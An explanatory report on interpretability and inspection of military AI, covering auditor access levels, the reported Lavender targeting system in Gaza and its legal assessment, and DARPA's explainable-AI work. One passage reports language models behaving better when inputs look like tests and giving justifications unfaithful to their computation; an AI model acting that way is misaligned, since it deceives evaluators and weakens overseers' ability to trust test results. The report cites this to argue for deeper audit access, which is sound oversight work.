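# Interpretability and Inspection Requirements for Military AI Systems

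## Opaque models and what an inspector can be shown

Armed forces use neural models to recognise objects in images, rank possible targets, draft plans and steer weapons. A government, military customer or treaty partner may set conditions on that use. Interpretability requirements cover how far somebody must be able to account for a model's outputs, and inspection requirements cover who may look inside it to check. Engineers wrote older software, such as fire-control programs, line by line, so another engineer could work out much of its behaviour by reading the code. Training produces the rule that a neural model applies, in the form of a very long list of numbers, and a person can have the complete list without being able to say why the model produced a given output. A system is *opaque* when nobody can trace its outputs to reasons that a person can check, even with full access to its code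 and numbers.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines military AI as any AI system that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. Image recognition software classifies objects in camera or radar data, for example as tanks, lorries or ambulances. Target recommendation software combines many sources to rank people, vehicles or buildings as candidates for attack. Language models can summarise intelligence and propose courses of action. All of these are *decision-support systems* as long as a human makes the decision. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The difference between the two can be small. Fujimoto and Benz mention contractors' command-and-control software that automatically assigns tasks to drones, and they expect such tools to eventually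 include the most advanced commercial models.

One trained model can serve on both sides of that border. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, therefore distinguishes the model, which is the trained network itself, from the system, which also includes the interface, data feeds, filters and setting. An inspection of an image model on an analyst's screen does not cover a missile that carries a copy of the model.

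### A network small enough to read

A neural model takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. An image enters as brightness values, and a sentence as a sequence of numbered word fragments. The model multiplies these inputs by its *weights*, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats the process in each layer until the last one produces the output. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, but the intermediate values, called *activations*, change. Training usually begins with arbitrary weights. A program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Nothing in this procedure requires any single weight to represent something a person would recognise.

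Consider a toy network that flags vehicles for an analyst. It has three inputs, each 1 or 0: the vehicle is moving (M), its engine is hot (H), it travels in a convoy (C). Two intermediate units, *u* and *v*, do the work:

*u* = max(0, 2M − 2H − C)

*v* = max(0, 2H − 2M − C)

The score is *u* + *v*, and the network flags the vehicle if the score exceeds 0.5. For a moving vehicle with a cold engine, in a convoy, *u* = max(0, 2 − 0 − 1) = 1 and *v* = max(0, 0 − 2 − 1) = 0, so the score is 1 and the network flags the vehicle. Anyone who knows basic arithmetic can check this entire computation.

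This vehicle was flagged because it was moving, in the sense that changing M to 0 and leaving everything else the same removes the flag. But the full list of cases shows that movement is a poor guide to whether the next vehicle will be flagged.

| M | H | C | *u* | *v* | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
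| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The rule flags a vehicle when exactly one of M and H holds. A moving vehicle with a hot engine therefore gets no flag, though it is presumably what an analyst would most want to see. The convoy input has a weight of −1 in both units, so it looks like evidence against flagging. It lowers the score from 2 to 1 but never changes the verdict. Someone who read the weights one at a time could easily get both points wrong, even if every weight was reported correctly.

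An inspector can recover the toy network's rule because there are only eight possible combinations of inputs. Each additional yes-or-no input doubles that number, so thirty inputs give more than a billion combinations. The units inside a large model also don't usually have meanings as tidy as "moving but cold", which is roughly what *u* represents. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses the word *feature* for any interpretable property that a network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Ideally each feature would have its own neuron (a unit like *u*), but real networks have a limited number of neurons, so a single neuron often encodes several unrelated features. Researchers therefore look for features in particular combinations of many activations. They also look for *circuits*, the small subnetworks that connect features and carry out one task. According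 to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, most of this work has so far recovered only fragments of a network's workings.

### Interpretability, explanation and traceability

People use these terms loosely, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka admit that the field has no agreed definitions. The differences matter when drafting a requirement, because a supplier can provide what one term describes without providing the rest.

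*Interpretability* is the study of what a model's weights and activations represent and how they produce its outputs. It answers the question "how does this model work?" For the toy network, an interpretability result would be the finding that *u* is above zero only for moving vehicles with cold engines and *v* only for stationary vehicles with hot ones, from which the rule follows for every vehicle. (Some authors keep "interpretable" for models that are transparent by design, such as a short decision tree. That is a narrower use.)

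An *explanation* tells a user why a system produced a particular output, for example "flagged because it was moving." It may or may not match the system's computation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites the American standards institute NIST, which says an accurate explanation must correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. The paper also cites evidence that when users ask language models to justify a decision, the models tend to give justifications that are unfaithful to the computation behind it. If a planning model writes a fluent paragraph about its own recommendation, somebody still has to establish by other means whether that paragraph is accurate.

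*Traceability* means keeping records from which people can later reconstruct a system's data, design and individual outputs. Suppose the toy network's records show that no vehicle in its training examples was both moving and hot. Training therefore never corrected the missing flag in that case. The formulas and the table don't show this gap in the training data, though even perfect records of that data would not by themselves have revealed the rule.

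The kind of explanation people need depends on their job. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, says that developers mostly need to understand a model's overall logic, so that they can predict and correct bad behaviour, while end-users need explanations of individual decisions. Accident investigators also need explanations of individual decisions, but after the event, so in practice they depend on whatever records the system kept.

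### Levels of access

The access an inspector is given limits what they can establish. The commonly used categories of access come from Casper and colleagues, who took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added some of their own. In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading commercial models consisted almost entirely of sending inputs and reading outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit. Queries can demonstrate a failure, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should always disclose what access they had, and that closer scrutiny requires deeper access.

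*Query-only (black-box) access* lets an inspector send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but nothing more. For example, the inspector can feed in several thousand labelled images that the developer has never seen and count the errors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the minimum for an informative audit. It yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and works with any internal design.

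*Internal access* (called white-box access when it is complete) is permission to read a model's weights and activations, and sometimes to change them in tests. Casper and colleagues illustrate its value with the example of checking whether a language model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only look for pandering in the answers. Access to activations also lets the auditor train a small classifier to tell from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, that is stronger evidence against this sort of flattery than any number of innocuous answers. An inspector could run the same test on a target recommendation model to see whether its activations encode a person's religion.

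A successful classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the output depends on it. To show dependence, the inspector has to intervene. In the toy network, setting *u* to 0 by hand while the input is the moving, cold vehicle removes the flag, so the flag came through *u*. This is why Hurel and colleagues list permission to read a model's internals separately from permission to write to them.

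Access to *training data and documents*, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box, covers the datasets, source code, design records and the developer's own test results. It adds the ability to search the training data. Outside researchers who searched widely used image and text datasets found previously overlooked hateful and abusive material. A military inspector might look for missing classes of vehicle, or for examples planted by an adversary, which relates to IARPA's search for hidden backdoors in trained models. This is a separate kind of access, not a higher level, because an inspector with every document but no connection to the model cannot run a test image.

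There are intermediate forms of access. Grey-box access exposes some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. What Casper and colleagues call *de facto* white-box access lets an auditor run any analysis on the model remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a version that uses protected hardware and a controlled channel for releasing results. These labels are not used consistently. Casper and colleagues' table excludes fine-tuning (further training on data of the auditor's choice) from grey-box access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes it. A contract that specifies only "grey-box access" therefore leaves much undefined, including whether the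 inspector may fine-tune the model.

Charnock and colleagues' main addition is to treat access to the model, information about it, and time separately. They combine the first two into three levels: AL1 (queries and minimal information), AL2 (partial internals and substantial information) and AL3 (full internals and comprehensive information). Too little time can cancel the benefits of both. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had about a week or less. With so little time, evaluators can seldom build new tests or repeat failed ones.

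In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four assurance levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. Only the highest level lets an auditor rule out material deception by the audited company, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. An inspector may therefore have deep access to a model and still rely on the developer's word that it is the model in service.

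Another argument for reading activations has emerged since 2024. Some recent language models produce different, often better-behaved, outputs when an input looks like a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an analysis by Anthropic of its model Mythos Preview, in which signs that the model was treating the situation as a test appeared in its written reasoning at a rate of 0.8 per cent, and in its internals, without any mention in the text, at 6.5 per cent. Apollo Research sells evaluations and has an interest in wider access, but Anthropic made the measurement. Query-only inspection relies heavily on the assumption that outputs under test are a fair sample of outputs in use, and this measurement weakens that assumption.

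Almost all of this work concerns commercial models and private evaluators. Hurel and colleagues explicitly exclude government regulators from their framework, so applying it to a defence ministry is an extrapolation.

### Who does the inspecting

Inspection means that someone other than the team that built the model examines it. In military use, the inspector could be the developer, the state's own government, the operator or a foreign state, and they start with very different levels of access to the model.

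The *developer* counts as an inspector only where a separate team does the examining. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams may have full access to a model and its training, while outside researchers can often only query it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic gave staff of the non-profit evaluator METR company laptops, office space and internal tools. It also gave up the right to block their publications, though it may ask them to remove certain details, including the model's architecture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, and one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, is to analyse model internals. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the arrangement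 falls short of the employee-level access the company's head had pledged. Such agreements set what inspectors may publish separately from what they may see. One contract described in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The state's *own government* acts through procurement offices, test agencies and auditors. It can require access in a contract, and American and British requirements for military AI affect what it asks for. If it buys a commercial model as a service, it may not have the model's weights.

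The *operator* is the unit that uses the system. It can usually only query the system and read an on-screen explanation, if the designers supplied one. But it sees the system under real conditions, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that controlled tests miss.

A foreign state, whether ally or rival, starts with only what it can observe from outside or obtain by agreement. Fujimoto and Benz list weights, code, training data and logs as the components governments would have to negotiate over before one could inspect another's system.

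## Lavender and the law on relying on unexplained target recommendations

Lavender is an Israeli military intelligence system that officers reportedly used in Gaza to identify suspected militants for attack. Most of what the public knows about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published that April with the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. If their account is right, the Israeli military bombed people's homes based on machine recommendations that nobody had to explain.

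### What the officers described

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed a person in his private home only if he was a senior commander, and only after analysts had cross-checked the evidence of his rank, found his address and established when he was there. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing such a target. Analysts could handle a few dozen names one at a time, but not tens of thousands, and the army had not routinely tracked junior members, so it turned to software.

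On this account, Lavender is a fairly ordinary trained classifier. The army gave it data about known members of two armed groups, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system learned which characteristics they shared, looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. People above a threshold became potential targets. Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist interviewed in netzpolitik.org's *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), calls the method positive-unlabelled learning, in which the data label some confirmed militants and nobody else. The score therefore measures how closely a person resembles the confirmed group. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that this group included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal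 Security Ministry. Including them would have taught the system to pick out civilians with similar communication patterns.

Lavender's exact inputs remain secret. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a machine of this type without naming it. His examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, although people also change phones and move because of a war.

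Four of the officers said Lavender marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that this was the peak and that the total depended on where the army set the score threshold. On days without enough high-scoring targets, he said, they attacked targets with lower scores. When the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, Lavender also marked police officers and civil defence staff.

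About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. From then on, the sources said, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had selected someone. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man, because the military wings have no women. In his experience, the most common mistake was selecting a son, brother or stranger to whom a militant had passed a phone, and checking for a male voice could not catch this. Two officers said that the rules in the first weeks allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target.

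The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted, and some defended the statistical approach. One said that the mass bombing of junior members stopped after the first week or two, though others date the permission to adopt the lists to about the same time. Another said that the army extended home tracking to everyone on the list some weeks later. Nobody has published how many people the army attacked because of a Lavender score.

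### The military's denial and the later evidence

In a statement that The Guardian published in full (*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024), the Israeli military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently, and that commanders assess each strike's expected civilian harm individually. A few days later, a spokesman defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

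Much of the military's account is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did over several weeks of war. The two accounts conflict directly over prediction, and one piece of evidence on that point does not depend on anonymous sources. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, identified as "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture, which the Israeli press had covered at the time. The lecture is good evidence that the military had a scoring system of this type, but the link to Lavender is the magazine's inference, and the colonel stressed that people make the final decisions.

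| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender exists and helps analysts prepare targets | Statements by the military | Confirmed |
| It scores people by likeness to known militants | Officers; the 2023 lecture describes a similar system | Testimony, denied |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | Testimony; the military denies that such a kill list exists |
| 90 per cent of a sample were correct | Officers, recalling an internal check | Testimony, with no independent audit |
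| Approval took about 20 seconds | B. | Testimony; the military says its rules require independent examination |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior target | Two officers | Testimony; the military says it assesses each strike individually |

Later work has added more testimony than proof. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), it also cautioned that Lavender's precise inputs were not fully accessible. In 2026 the documentary *NAZA* presented 24 disguised Israeli soldiers and intelligence personnel, some of whom described widespread use of AI to gather often faulty intelligence. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes that the film's co-director, Yuval Abraham, wrote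 many of the earlier investigations, so the film is not an independent check on them. The military's spokesman, judging by the promotional material, called the film's allegations false, according to Jewish News' *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel*. The prime minister reportedly ordered officials to identify and prosecute the interviewees (The Irish Times, *‘You hack her phone, then you kill her’*, 2026). The order suggests that the government believes the interviewees are real insiders, but it does not confirm what they said.

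RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. Most of that work would not require understanding the model. A log of scores, thresholds and approval times, together with the worksheets from the sample, would settle the main disputes, so Lavender is a problem of traceability as much as of interpretability. Even good logs might not reveal the error rate in use, because the army may have recorded mistaken killings as successes. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile Turkish summary of later reporting by the same magazine, relays a claim that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed on the basis of the algorithm's flag.

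### What a ten per cent error rate implies

An error rate of ten per cent would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there wrongly. This figure depends on several assumptions, most of which would raise the number if they were false.

Staff reportedly drew the sample from people whom Lavender had already selected, so the ten per cent is the share of those selections that were wrong, and multiplying it by the length of the list gives an estimate of the total number of wrong selections. Gaza had more than two million residents who were not militants, so a supplier could truthfully describe the same 3,700 errors as misidentifying less than 0.2 per cent of civilians. A contract that sets a maximum "error rate" must therefore specify whether the rate is a share of the people selected or of all civilians.

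The sample also has to be large enough. "Several hundred" is vague, but if staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the number of wrongly listed people would lie between roughly 2,400 and 5,000.

The official 10 per cent error rate also assumes that the threshold has not changed since staff took the sample, but B.'s testimony contradicts this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict threshold selects 20,000 people, of whom 10 per cent are wrongly selected. Lowering it adds 17,000 less certain cases, of which 30 per cent are errors. The list of 37,000 now contains 7,100 errors (2,000 + 5,100), or about 19 per cent, but the official figure is still 10 per cent.

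Finally, the calculation assumes that the checkers used the right definition of a correct result. They reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, but a ministry clerk may be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. The calculation also does not measure how many people were killed. Some people on the list may never have been attacked, a correctly listed man may have given away the phone that the army was tracking, and the estimate leaves out any relatives and neighbours who were killed.

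### Distinction

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, long predates neural models, so the legal argument against opacity rests on its general duties. Kwik and Van Engers (2021) develop this argument in *Algorithmic fog of war* and conclude that a state can hardly use a fully opaque system and still meet its obligations. They write mainly about robots and leave aside digital systems that support tactical decisions, so applying their reasoning to Lavender extends it. Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty that contains many of these rules. But much of this law binds all states as custom, and the Israeli military accepts the rules on proportionality and precautions in its statement on Lavender.

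The first duty is distinction, which requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and direct attacks only at military targets. A weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target is unlawful in itself, and using an accurate weapon against civilians is also unlawful. As the Israeli military states the rule, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. A Lavender score measures how closely a person resembles known militants, not whether he meets either criterion.

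Reasons seem necessary here because an officer who sees only a score cannot tell whether it reflects conduct that matters in law. Suppose two men both score 85, one because he has sent orders to a rocket crew and the other because he has a brother in Hamas and has moved house twice. Only the first man's score reflects such conduct.

A known error rate can still help justify relying on unexplained recommendations. Kwik and Van Engers accept that the law has never required perfect accuracy and that lawyers assess a weapon's reliability by its overall performance. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. The tribunal did not need to know why each rocket landed where it did. By the same logic, a classifier that errs rarely enough might count as discriminating. But engineers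 know how range and wind change a rocket's scatter, whereas a classifier's error rate may change with the threshold, the population and people's phone habits in ways that nobody can predict without understanding what it has learned. States have also not agreed on how low the rate must be. Article 50 of the protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt.

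### Precautions in attack

Those who plan an attack must take all feasible steps to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. What is feasible depends partly on the pressures of war, but planners still have a duty to check the target, and they do not meet it by rereading the same score.

An explanation would help an analyst decide what to check. If a display showed that a high score came mostly from one phone, the analyst could check whether it had passed to someone else, which is the error that B. met most often. But an analyst can also verify a target without an explanation. If separate surveillance shows the man entering a weapons store with other fighters, it hardly matters how the model found him. Precautions require evidence about the person, and an explanation of the model's reasoning is only one way to get it. The military's claim that analysts examine each target independently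 is therefore very important to its defence, because Lavender's opacity matters much less if they do.

A known error rate cannot replace this step where a check is possible. A rate of one in ten means that checking will often save somebody's life. Whether longer checks were feasible depends on the time they would take. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At one hour each, 100 officers working eight-hour days would need about 46 days. That is slow for an army at war, but not impossible, and an officer who defended the practice to +972 Magazine described it as a choice, saying that junior militants did not justify the manpower. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher who also speaks in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, argues that 20-second checks clearly breach the duty to verify. She relies on press investigations with anonymous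 sources, so her conclusion depends on the reliability of their testimony. She also warns of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much, which is relevant to DARPA's attempt to build explanations that users can read.

*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* adds that attackers must take all of these precautions before and while assessing proportionality, the rule against civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A wrong identification also makes that assessment wrong, because killing a man who is not a militant brings no military advantage to weigh against the civilian harm.

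### The reasonable commander

The law judges commanders by what they knew or should have known before the attack. It does not punish those who acted in good faith on a reasonable but mistaken expectation. But commanders must consider all relevant information, including the equipment's characteristics and how it performs in the conditions at hand.

Kwik and Van Engers expect a commander to have a reasonable understanding of how a system will behave in the situation at hand, but not to study the model's internals while lives are at stake. That understanding should come from earlier work, in which developers look for weaknesses during design and testing and turn them into plain instructions on when not to use the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. According to Kwik and Van Engers, a main cause was that the designers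 had not looked properly for the system's weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them either.

A commander can therefore rely on a tested error rate as long as the conditions of the test still hold. An officer using Lavender who knew that the army had lowered the threshold since the test could not reasonably keep assuming a ten per cent error rate. He would need a new sample to estimate the rate again, though he might not need to know why the model chose a particular name.

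Opacity also affects who can be held responsible. Criminal law generally requires that the accused foresaw the result, and the International Criminal Court asks whether he knew that it would occur in the ordinary course of events. A user who doesn't understand a system can say that he foresaw nothing. Kwik and Van Engers draw a comparison with an American case about a trader named Coscia, whose algorithm manipulated a market. The court inferred intent largely from testimony that he had asked for an algorithm that would do this. If the algorithm had learned to manipulate the market by itself while maximising profit, the case against him would have been much harder to make. A published error rate partly removes this defence. An officer who approves 1,000 names at a known error rate of one in ten expects about 100 mistakes, although he cannot say which names are wrong. It is far from clear whether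 this amounts to knowledge about any single attack.

### Article 36 reviews and decision-support systems

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review before any commander receives the system. States that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A review can reject a system or attach conditions to its use. Each state reviews its own weapons. Some governments proposed an international mechanism when they drafted the protocol, but the idea lacked wide support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that more than 170 states have joined the protocol but fewer than 20 are known to carry out reviews. He counts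 Israel among the few non-parties that do. In 2016 Israel praised such reviews as the best way to ensure lawful means of warfare, but did not call them a customary obligation.

A reviewer of an opaque system has little to rely on except test results. William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results. For example, the toy vehicle network would pass as a detector of moving vehicles in any test where every vehicle had a cold engine.

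Boothby does not conclude that such a system must fail its review. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a required level for each kind of use, depending on its purpose and the consequences of failure. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might require a ten, and military uses of force in general a high or very high score. Good test results would raise a system's score, as would reducing the part of the process that nobody can explain. The proposal is practical, but it depends on a measure of opacity that researchers are still developing. It also depends on the tests matching real use, and Boothby insists that a change in the intended use calls for new legal advice. Lavender reportedly went from an auxiliary tool to a list that officers adopted automatically. Under Boothby's approach, that change would have needed its own review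 even if the software stayed the same.

It is unsettled whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. The drafters did not define "weapon", "means" or "method", and an article on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law and policy blog (ICRC 2022) criticizes discussion of military AI for often overlooking decision aids. One can argue that a way of selecting targets is a method of warfare in the ordinary sense, and that software which determines whom aircraft bomb affects civilians as much as the bomb's guidance system. The counterargument is that intelligence staff have long used maps, card indexes and databases, which nobody regards as weapons. Boothby assumes that reviews will extend to decision support, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks to reviews of cyber weapons for criteria to identify which AI tools deserve scrutiny.

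The most workable test for whether a system needs Article 36 review is probably how directly its output leads to an attack. Under this test, Article 36 would cover a list that officers approve in 20 seconds but not a database that analysts consult along with other sources. The legal dispute over Lavender would therefore depend on the factual one, and a state that could show its system was only a database would not have to review it.

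### The case against a duty to explain

Kwik and Van Engers concede that humanitarian law does not explicitly prohibit opaque AI, and they do not expect a new treaty soon. No treaty rule mentions explainability. Defenders of opaque systems can reasonably reply that the law requires results and care but lets states decide how to achieve them.

They can add that armies have always relied on sources they could not fully check. An informant says that a man belongs to a cell. His handler knows how often he has been right before, but may know little about how he learned this. If his record is good enough to act on, it is hard to see why an equally good record should not be enough for a model. Human judgement can be worse than either. B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. (Whether a well-tested opaque system can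 be ethically preferable to a transparent one is a separate argument.)

The comparison with informants is only partly fair, because a handler can ask an informant how he knows and can sometimes check the answer. A single informant also supplies a limited number of names, while a mistaken pattern in a model affects every name on a list of thousands. Boothby, in the Lieber Institute article, grants that people make mistakes, perhaps more as warfare speeds up, but argues that others can usually identify, understand and learn from a human error, while the cause of a model's error may stay hidden for too long. However, soldiers also often rely on intuition they could not put into words, for example when they judge whether an approaching civilian is a threat.

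Legal writers also disagree about how such tools will change the law. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* predicts that AI will make some of the law's vaguer elements more objective. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could decline as armed forces substitute probabilities for the qualitative judgements that the law requires. The reported use of Lavender fits Human Rights Watch's concern better, since a single sample seems to have replaced the examination of individual cases.

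A commander who receives a name from an informant must also do what is feasible to confirm it, so the informant argument does not remove the duty to verify. The legal objection is therefore strongest where a model's output is the only evidence against a person. If analysts have independent evidence about each target, the law can permit an opaque model that suggests where they should look.

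## DARPA's programme for explanations that users can read

From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, paid universities and companies to build models that would show users which evidence had produced a recommendation, so that analysts could decide more easily what to verify. Its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme was the first large military attempt to make modern neural models explainable to operators. The term is older and, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), comes from a US Army command-training system whose explanations dealt with the soldiers' task and not with how the AI worked.

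### What DARPA asked for

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines an explainable system as one that can give a human user its reasons, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Gunning was a programme manager at DARPA, and Aha led the evaluation. DARPA also wanted users to learn when the system fails, when they can trust it and how to correct its errors.

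DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was an intelligence analyst who must decide which results to pursue from software that sifts large collections of images, video and text and raises many false alarms. The other was an operator who sends out an autonomous vehicle and needs to predict what it will do on its next mission. Eleven teams built systems for one or both users. A separate team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent government evaluator. In the first phase the teams chose their own test problems, which included answering questions about pictures, detecting pedestrians, playing the strategy game StarCraft II and flying simulated drones. The teams' results are therefore hard to compare, and few of the problems resembled combat.

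The evaluation plan had four conditions. In three of them, participants would use a team's system with an explanation of every output, with partial explanations, or with none. In the fourth, the control, they would use a conventional model that could not produce explanations. The control matters because redesigning a model to make it explainable may also make it less accurate. Comparing the system with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, while comparing it with the control shows whether the whole redesign was worthwhile. The evaluators planned to measure users' satisfaction, their task performance, their ability to predict the system's behaviour in new situations, and whether they knew when to trust or doubt it.

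### Saliency maps, surrogates and readable models

A *saliency map* colours each pixel of an image according to how much it mattered for the model's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula for the simplest version, the gradient of the score with respect to the input:

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*(*x*) / ∂*x*

Here *x* is the image as a list of brightness values, and *S*(*x*) is the model's score for one class, such as "tank". *E*(*x*) contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The calculation takes little compute, because training already uses similar gradients to adjust the weights. It normally requires access to the model's internals.

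The toy vehicle network from the beginning of this report shows what a gradient can miss. For a moving vehicle with a cold engine in a convoy, only the unit *u* = 2M − 2H − C is active, so the gradient is 2 for movement, −2 for heat and −1 for the convoy. If the engine is hot, both units are off and a slight change to any input leaves them off, so the gradient is zero for all three inputs. The user gets a blank map for the kind of vehicle that the network wrongly ignores, even though the network would have flagged it if the engine were cold.

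*Integrated gradients* is a method that tries to fix this. Someone chooses a baseline input to represent the absence of any features, often a black image. The software adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two:

*E*(*x*) = (*x* − *x*₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*₀ + *α*(*x* − *x*₀)) / ∂*x* d*α*

The result depends on the baseline *x*₀. If the baseline for the ignored vehicle is three zeros, both units stay off along the whole path and the map is blank again. If it is a moving, cold vehicle in a convoy, the method assigns −1 to the hot engine, which correctly accounts for the drop in score from 1 to 0.

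*Local surrogate models* work without internal access. The software takes one input, makes many variants of it, for example by hiding parts of a picture, and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple model that reproduces these scores as closely as possible near the original input, and shows it to the user. DARPA called this strategy model induction. Gunning and Aha cite one such system, LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. A later variant produces short rules called anchors. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, explain that a rule is an anchor if changing the features it leaves out does not change the prediction. For the toy network, "moving with a cold engine" is an anchor, because the convoy input never changes the verdict. The rule is accurate, but a user who sees only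 that rule will not learn that the network also flags stationary vehicles with hot engines.

Developers can also build a model that is readable from the start, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds up a few points. Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models instead of on explanations of opaque ones. She reasoned that a surrogate cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases misdescribes the other 10 per cent, and the user does not know which cases those are. Rudin also denied that readable models usually have to be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests.

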